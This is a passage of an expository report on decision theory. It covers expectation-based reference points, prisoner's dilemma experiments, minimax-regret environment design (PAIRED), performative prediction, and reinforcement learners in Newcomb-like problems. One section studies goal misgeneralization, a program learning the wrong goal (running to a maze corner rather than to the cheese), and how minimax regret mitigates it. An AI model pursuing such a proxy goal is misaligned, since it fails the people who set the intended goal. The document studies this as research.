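Kőszegi and Rabin derive the range of prices for which both plans are stable. With these weights, it runs from two thirds to one and a half times the item's value, or from about 5.33 to 12. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which she buys with probability 7/9 when the price is 10. They call it unstable. If she thinks she is slightly more likely than that to buy, she strictly prefers buying, and if she thinks she is slightly less likely, she strictly prefers not buying.

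To choose among several equilibria, they assume that people pick the best of the plans they know they would follow through on. They call this the preferred personal equilibrium. Here it selects not buying, and so does the choice-acclimating concept. Dennis's rule of choosing the best fixed point is similar, but the preferred personal equilibrium is easier to justify because the buyer's plan creates the expectation that later affects her utility.

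### Insurance as a prisoner's dilemma

The rule cannot make the two concepts agree if the best option is not a personal equilibrium. Kőszegi and Rabin discuss a person who faces a 50% chance of losing $100 and can insure against it for $55. With the weights used above, both concepts recommend insurance at that price. At $70 they disagree, by the following calculation, which uses their formulas but is not in the paper:

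| What the person expected | Insure for $70 | Take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| To insure | −70 | −45 |
| To take the risk | −125 | −75 |

Taking the risk is better whichever choice the person expects to make, so it is the only personal equilibrium. But insuring when expecting to insure is worth −70, while taking the risk when expecting to take it is worth −75. These payoffs satisfy the same inequalities as the prisoner's dilemma, with insuring in place of cooperating and the person's own expectation in place of the opponent's choice.

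For Kőszegi and Rabin, which of the two concepts applies depends on when the person decides, so the two are not rival theories of rationality. Someone who decides just before the outcome cannot change what she has been expecting, so she will be tempted to save the premium. Someone who commits long in advance will have adjusted her expectations by the time she learns the outcome, and in this example she would gain from signing the contract early.

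So a causal theorist can use both concepts. With early commitment, the choice causes the expectation, and the expectation should change when she considers another option. The game against a copy is more controversial because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's.

A dominated option can also be optimal under the choice-acclimating concept. If losses count three times as much as gains, a free 10% chance of winning $100 is worth −8 to someone who has had time to expect it, because the probable disappointment outweighs the hope. She would refuse it if she had to decide far in advance, even though accepting is better for any fixed expectation. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that nobody chooses a dominated option in a personal equilibrium, and that people who commit early will avoid risk at least as much as people who decide late, provided gains and losses each have a constant weight.

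### Testing whether expectations follow the choice

In principle, experimenters can separate these concepts by observing what people choose. Sprenger keeps one option fixed and varies the other. Suppose a participant chooses between a 50% chance of $10 and a guaranteed amount. The next table gives the guaranteed amount that would be as attractive as the gamble, calculated for this report by counting losses double.

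| What determines the expectation | Gamble stays fixed | Certain amount stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed option | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Whatever the participant chooses | $2.50 | $2.50 |

If the fixed option sets the expectation, people should avoid risk less when that option is a gamble. If the expectation follows the choice, people should avoid risk equally whichever option is fixed.

Sprenger (2015), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, found such a difference in two experiments, both between different participants and within the same participants across conditions. An earlier version of the paper describes participants as virtually risk neutral when the gamble was fixed, as the upper left cell predicts. This is evidence against a model where expectations always follow the choice. But Sprenger has to assume that participants treat the fixed option as what they expect to receive. A fixed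 option may also affect people in other ways, such as by attracting more attention.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that old expectations can persist. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an analysis of the television game "Deal or No Deal", in which contestants can exchange an unknown prize for a guaranteed sum. After several rounds of bad news, contestants turned down better offers, as if comparing them with the larger prizes they had hoped for. By contrast, Kőszegi and Rabin also cite experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu in which people valued a risky prospect below its worst possible outcome, which the choice-acclimating concept allows in some cases and personal equilibrium does not.

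Most experiments in this field test only whether expectations matter, and their results have been mixed. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) argues that one reason is the assumption that everyone dislikes losses more than they like equal gains. Some people have the opposite attitude and should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite way, so averaging the two groups can hide an effect that exists in both.

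Their first experiment had 500 participants at the University of California, San Diego, who could earn money by transcribing blurry Greek text. The researchers first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses by asking how many rows they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay, some certain and some risky. Participants then chose how much to work under two further payment schemes. Both schemes gave them a 50% chance of earning 20 cents per row. Otherwise they would receive a fixed sum, however much they had done:

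| Condition | Chance of a fixed $20 | Chance of a fixed $0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 45% |
| High | 45% | 5% |

The benefit of transcribing another row is the same in both conditions, so a model that leaves out expectations predicts the same amount of work. Someone who dislikes losses should work more in the High condition, so that if they are paid by the row, their earnings fall less far short of the $20 they might have received.

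A second experiment, with 1,024 participants, studied whether people exchange one item for another. In both experiments, about three quarters of participants were loss averse and one quarter weighed gains more heavily than losses. People who were more loss averse tended to respond more to higher expectations in the predicted direction. The theory predicts a negative average effect among those who weighed gains more heavily. The effect was significantly negative in one experiment, but in the other it was positive, though smaller than for loss-averse participants. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, an earlier paper containing some of the exchange data, reports that the differences between the groups also appeared in an exact replication.

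The results support the idea that expectations affect choices, but the work experiment does not distinguish between the two equilibrium concepts. If gains and losses have constant weights and earnings by the row stay below $20, both concepts predict that loss-averse people will work more in the High condition. In a personal equilibrium, this is because the whole range of stable plans shifts upward. In a choice-acclimating one, it is because extra work brings earnings closer to an outcome that has become more likely. (This comparison is this report's own.) Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that the results differed quantitatively from the theory's predictions, and they suggest that attention, anchoring or the status quo may play a part.

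### Cooperation when the other player's choice is unknown

Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma come closer to Dennis's original example. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky had 80 Princeton undergraduates play a series of games, including several prisoner's dilemmas. Each dilemma appeared in three versions, in which participants chose without knowing what the other player had done, after learning that the other player had cooperated, or after learning that the other player had defected. Two later studies, by Li and Taplin in 2002 and by Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang in 2006, made the same comparison. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

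| Study | Other had defected | Other had cooperated | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

Once participants know the other player's action, their own choice gives them no more evidence about it, and both readings recommend defection to anyone who cares only about the payoffs. The readings can differ only when the action is unknown. In a typical game in Shafir and Tversky's study, cooperating earned 75 points if the other player cooperated and 25 if not, while defecting earned 85 or 30. If a participant thinks the other player will match their choice with probability s, an evidential calculation favours cooperation when

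25 + 50s > 85 − 55s,

so s has to be above about 57%.

People who cooperate out of kindness or fairness complicate the comparison. Someone who would cooperate with a known cooperator may reasonably cooperate when unsure, but someone who would defect in both known cases has no such reason. If the same people face all three versions and treat the other player's action as fixed, the cooperation rate in the third column should not exceed the sum of the first two. It does exceed the sum in Shafir and Tversky's data, where the sum is 19%, and in those of Busemeyer and colleagues, where it is 25%. Li and Taplin's sum is 51%, so their averages can be explained without evidential reasoning. Shafir and Tversky also looked at individual choices, and in about a quarter of the sets of three, the participant defected in both known cases but cooperated when not told the other player's choice.

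Even this pattern does not show that participants treated their choice as evidence. Shafir and Tversky suggested that some people act as if they could influence the other player without really believing it, which they called quasi-magical thinking. They also suggested that people may fail to work through the possibilities one at a time. Work by the economist Rachel Croson supports the second explanation. She asked some players to predict the other player's action before choosing, and those players cooperated less. It is not obvious why the question should have changed their choice if they had been reasoning carefully from a belief that their action was correlated with the other player's.

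In 2021, Ziano and colleagues tested 890 online participants on two related problems from a separate paper by Tversky and Shafir, one about taking a second gamble and one about a holiday. In the original studies, people seemed to choose differently when they did not know an outcome. The holiday result replicated, but the gamble result did not. Neither problem involves another player, so the replication does not settle what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. It is still another reason for caution, because it suggests that the effect of not knowing an outcome varies with the kind of decision.

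Shafir and Tversky also ran a version of Newcomb's problem with 40 participants. They told participants that a computer program had used their earlier choices to predict whether they would take one box or two, and that it was right about 85% of the time. One box contained $20, and the other contained $250 if the program had predicted that the participant would take only that box. About 65% took one box. An evidential calculation gives an expected $212.50 for taking one box and $57.50 for taking both. This result fits evidential reasoning better than the prisoner's dilemma results do, because the experimenters told participants about the correlation, but some participants may have thought that taking both boxes was greedy or risky.

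A more direct test would be to ask participants, before they choose, to predict what the other player will do if they cooperate and what the other player will do if they defect. Experimenters would then ask whether the other player would have acted differently if the participant had chosen differently. Someone whose two predictions differ but who answers no to the last question treats their choice as evidence of what the other player will do, without believing it influences the other player. Asking only what cooperators and defectors expect of others is not enough, since optimistic people may cooperate because they expect cooperation.

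Such a test could show which reading people use, but not which one they should use. If two thirds of people take one box, a causal theorist can say that they are mistaken. Paying participants according to a real and accurate predictor would not settle this either, since two-boxers already expect one-boxers to earn more. The case of Kőszegi and Rabin's buyers is different, because an experiment can in principle discover whether a person's expectations have adjusted by the time of the outcome.

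## Experiments with systems that learn from worlds that depend on them

Researchers who train a computer program can set how its environment would respond to a different choice, whereas with people they can only ask what someone thinks the response would be. Most of the programs below use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to increase them.

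### Environments designed around the agent

In the fourth chapter of his thesis, Dennis considers a designer who trains a program in simulation but leaves some features of the simulation open, such as where the walls of a maze stand. He calls the task of filling them in automatically "unsupervised environment design". An environment policy Λ gives, for every policy π the program might have, a probability distribution over the possible settings θ of these features. The value of π is

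V(π) = the average of U(π, θ), with θ drawn from Λ(π).

The policy appears twice, as in U(σ, B(σ)), so an environment policy Λ has the form of an agent-referential belief. Training in random environments is the special case where Λ gives every policy the same distribution over environments. In worst-case training, Λ gives each policy the environment where it earns least, which corresponds to the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy".

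Dennis prefers a third rule, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a setting is the gap between what it earns there and the most any policy could earn there. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

He gives two examples where the other rules do badly. In the first, one policy earns 0 in both of two environments, and another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule picks the first policy because its worst result is 0 rather than −1. In the second example, one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, while each of its five rivals earns 100 in four of them and 0 in the remaining one. Training in random environments favors a rival, which averages 80. Minimax regret picks the better policy in both examples, because its largest regret is 1 rather than 100 in the first and 25 rather than 100 in the second.

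### Why a claim about regret is not enough

The claim "the world is the one where your regret is highest" is a natural way to express this rule, but an agent that accepts it on the agent-referential reading maximises its payoff in that world rather than minimising its regret. A variation on "guess the bit" that does not appear in the thesis shows how much the two can differ. A correct guess earns 10, except in a jackpot world, where any guess earns 100. The agent can also waste its turn, which earns 50 in the jackpot world and nothing elsewhere.

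| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Jackpot | Largest regret | Payoff where regret is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Waste the turn | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Minimax regret recommends the coin toss. Of these four policies, the claim recommends wasting the turn, which is worse than the coin toss in every world. An agent that throws away 50 has its largest regret in the jackpot world, so it is allowed to believe that it is in that world. In the terms of Theorem 5, the claim assists a suboptimal strategy. The problem remains with other mixtures. If the agent wastes its turn slightly more than a ninth of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, its regret is still largest in the jackpot world, and it expects about 94.

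Dennis repairs this in an appendix by building a more complicated environment policy. He first gives each policy a baseline distribution over worlds, chosen so that every policy has the same expected payoff C. (Policies that are worse than another in every possible comparison need separate treatment.) He then moves probability toward or away from the world where the policy's regret is largest. Let v be the policy's payoff in that world minus C, and let c be the negative of its largest regret, suitably rescaled. Giving that world a weight of c/v and the baseline the remaining weight makes the expected payoff

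C + (c/v) × v = C + c.

Maximising this is the same as minimising the largest regret. In the example, if C = 20 and c is minus a tenth of the regret, the coin toss is worth 19.5, each definite guess 19, and wasting the turn 15.

However, the repaired belief no longer matches the original sentence. For an agent that wastes its turn, the baseline gives the jackpot world a probability of 40%, and the construction lowers this to 30%. The construction makes the world of highest regret less likely because the agent earns too much there. A designer would also need to know every policy's largest regret before writing the belief down, so the construction loses the short specification that motivated self-referential claims.

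Dennis proves a more general result by similar means. An environment policy can represent any ranking of finitely many deterministic policies, provided the ranking treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal and never places one policy above another when the first's best outcome is worse than the second's worst. Nearly every decision rule meets these conditions, so the fact that a rule has the form of an agent-referential belief is little reason to favour it.

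### PAIRED

The chapter's training method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses regret directly to train three programs together. An adversary builds an environment, and a protagonist and an antagonist each try to solve it. The method estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The adversary gains nothing by building an impossible maze, because the protagonist and the antagonist both fail in it.

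Each program adjusts to the other two as they currently are. If training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy is best for the environments the adversary actually builds, and those environments are the ones where that policy does worst compared with the antagonist's. This has the form of a strategy-referential fixed point, because the protagonist does not take into account that a different policy would have led the adversary to build different environments.

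Dennis proves that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at such an equilibrium if the adversary and the antagonist jointly make a best response to the protagonist. The game is zero-sum in regret, so the minimax theorem applies, as it did for the worst-case claim. If each makes a best response only individually, he can guarantee only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist is weak.

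*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), the conference paper behind the chapter, introduced PAIRED and tested it on mazes. The programs could see only a small area around them. The adversary chose where to put the agent, then the goal, then each obstacle. The researchers trained each method from five random starting points (seeds) and then ran ten trials per seed in each of several new mazes. The two hardest gave these success rates:

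| Test maze | PAIRED | Worst-case environments | Random environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All the methods transferred well to an empty room and to one with 50 scattered blocks, although worst-case training did noticeably worse with the blocks. Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable mazes during training. Two variants in which the antagonist could not coordinate with the adversary still solved some hard mazes but did worse than the original, as one would expect from the theorem. Five seeds are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. The experiment compares ways of choosing environments, so it does not test either reading.

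By 2023, PAIRED had fallen behind the strongest methods, which had no learned adversary and replayed environments where the agent's estimated regret was high. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) brought PAIRED to a comparable level with changes that included rewarding the programs for more varied behaviour.

### Regret and learning the wrong goal

More recently, researchers have studied whether minimax regret can stop a program from learning the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to that corner instead, and ignore cheese elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Dennis, studied when it can happen.

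If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward can therefore produce such a mouse. Minimax regret rules this out because the mouse's regret in those mazes is large no matter how rare they are. The mouse can see the whole maze, so in principle one policy could be optimal in every maze and have zero regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of zero loses at most 0.01 in any maze, and therefore at most 0.01 on average over any mixture of mazes it later meets.

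This theorem concerns the policy that minimax regret selects, but training may not find that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of training mazes that separated the true goal from the false one. With random training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two of the worlds until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some needed even fewer of these mazes.

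The best method made new mazes by slightly changing existing ones and used a separate algorithm to calculate the highest possible reward in each. With this method, the mouse learned the right goal in all three worlds, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But designers usually cannot calculate the highest possible reward, so the practical alternative was to estimate it from the best result the mouse had achieved in a maze. This estimate makes regret look small wherever the mouse has never done well. In the most complicated world, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, the same method with this estimate did worse than random training.

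### Predictions that change their own data

The same pair of concepts appears in research on prediction. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Write L(m, m′) for the average loss of model m′ on the data that result from using model m. A model m is performatively stable if

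L(m, m) ≤ L(m, m′) for every alternative m′,

and performatively optimal if

L(m, m) ≤ L(m′, m′) for every alternative m′.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, while an optimal model is the best one when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce. The first comparison has the same form as the strategy-referential reading, and the second has the same form as the agent-referential reading.

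For example, let the model be a single number x with the loss

½x² − xy,

where the outcome y has a mean of 1 + x/4. If the mean of y were fixed, the best x would equal it. A stable x therefore satisfies x = 1 + x/4, which gives 4/3. To find the optimal x, one substitutes the mean first. The average loss is then

½x² − x(1 + x/4) = ¼x² − x,

which is lowest at x = 2.

| x | Mean of y | Average loss | Best x for these data |
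|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 4/3 | −0.89 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 3/2 | −1 | 3/2 |

An engineer who starts at 0 and repeatedly refits the model to the latest data gets 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, approaching 4/3. If the engineer started at 2, refitting would give 1.5, which is further from the better model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data a stable model produces cannot refute the claim that the model is optimal.

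 The optimal model is better here, but someone who only ever refits to current data would never find out.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the two can be. Suppose the data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, and the loss curves upward in the model with a strength of at least γ. Then every stable model lies within

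2Lε/γ

of every optimal one. In the example, ε is 1/4 and γ is 1. If x has to lie between 0 and 2, L is 2, so the bound is 1. The actual distance is 2/3.

The bound is not very informative when the data respond strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can even be the worst one available. For example, if the loss stays the same but the mean of y is 0.6x, each refit multiplies x by 0.6, so the model converges to 0, the only stable value. But the average loss is then −0.1x², which is highest at 0.

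There may also be no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Refitting makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although a prediction of exactly 1/2 is optimal for squared error. This is the same failure as in the version of "guess the bit" where ties go to 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps in the outcome often arise when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold, as a bank might when it approves loans.

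None of this requires evidential decision theory. Perdomo and colleagues describe the data as the result of an intervention, since using the model causes the data to change. A causal theorist who had to pick one model and keep it would therefore choose x = 2 in the first example. The stable value of 4/3 comes from ignoring the model's effect on the data.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

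In reinforcement learning, people may respond to a program's policy as well as to its individual actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, and careful driving may look best. But once drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut them off more often, an effect that the experiment does not show.

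They study programs that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose whichever looks best. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the program's policy but not its next action. If the program takes one box with probability p, the average rewards are

- 10p for taking one box
- 10p + 5 for taking both
- 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But a program with that policy earns 15 whenever it experiments with taking both, so it estimates that taking both is better. If its policy converges, it converges to taking both, which earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove that, if such a program keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy.

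At least one ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner always gives most of the probability to the action that looks best, so it never settles on this policy. Learners whose probabilities change gradually with the estimated values can do better. In a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, they reliably found that policy in simulations if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In another problem, even these learners almost surely never converge, because any small departure from the only ratifiable policy pushes them further away.

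The results in Newcomb's problem depend on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues note that if it predicts the action itself and the program cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With a perfect predictor and the same payoffs, taking one box always earns 10 and taking both always earns 5, so the same kind of program learns to take one. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an earlier test in which basic learners facing Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma also settled on the action with the highest expected utility.

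Results also depend on what the program assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite research on learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. These learners compare 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both, which is the agent-referential calculation, and converge to the better policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the 2021 results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For simple Newcomb-like problems, it implements an agent that plans for the lowest expected reward its uncertainty allows. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a broader set of tests, in which the environment simulates the agent and reacts to what it would have done.

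### Language models

Training can have the same effect on language models. A common method has a model make several attempts at a task, then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* explains how this can favour defection when a model plays against itself. Suppose, with Dennis's payoffs, that the model cooperates in 80% of its attempts and each attempt faces an opponent with the same 80% chance of cooperating. Cooperating then earns 1.6 on average and defecting 2.6, while the average over all attempts is 1.8. Training therefore reinforces defection, although the model would earn 2 if it always cooperated and 1 if it always defected.

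The post reports that Kimi, a language model from Moonshot AI, became more favourable to causal decision theory after such training. If this carries over to other situations, training on a game that rewards defection could change what a model recommends in philosophical discussions. But if each opponent had to repeat the attempt's action, the same method would reinforce cooperation. Someone who thinks one should defect against a copy could call this result a mistake in training, just as someone who favours cooperation could object to the first.

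Researchers can also put the decision problems to language models as questions. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, DTBench contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. 407 of them test reasoning and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. Epoch AI's chart shows accuracy only on the reasoning questions. A high score means that a model can work out what the decision theories imply, whichever one it prefers.

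*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead uses Newcomb-like questions to measure how similar two models are, by how often they give the same answer. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. The paper reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. But agreement on a questionnaire does not show that the models' choices in a game are correlated, just as two coins being identical does not make their flips correlated. One sample question describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. The paper classes this as a question about attitudes, although evidential and causal decision theorists would both answer no but would disagree about whether to set an alarm.

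A trained system's choices may also reflect the views of whoever rewards it. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and the situation determines which one describes the agent's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who sees the action but not the contents of the box could score the action using either evidential or causal decision theory. An agent that learned only from these scores would take one box under an evidential overseer and both under a causal one.
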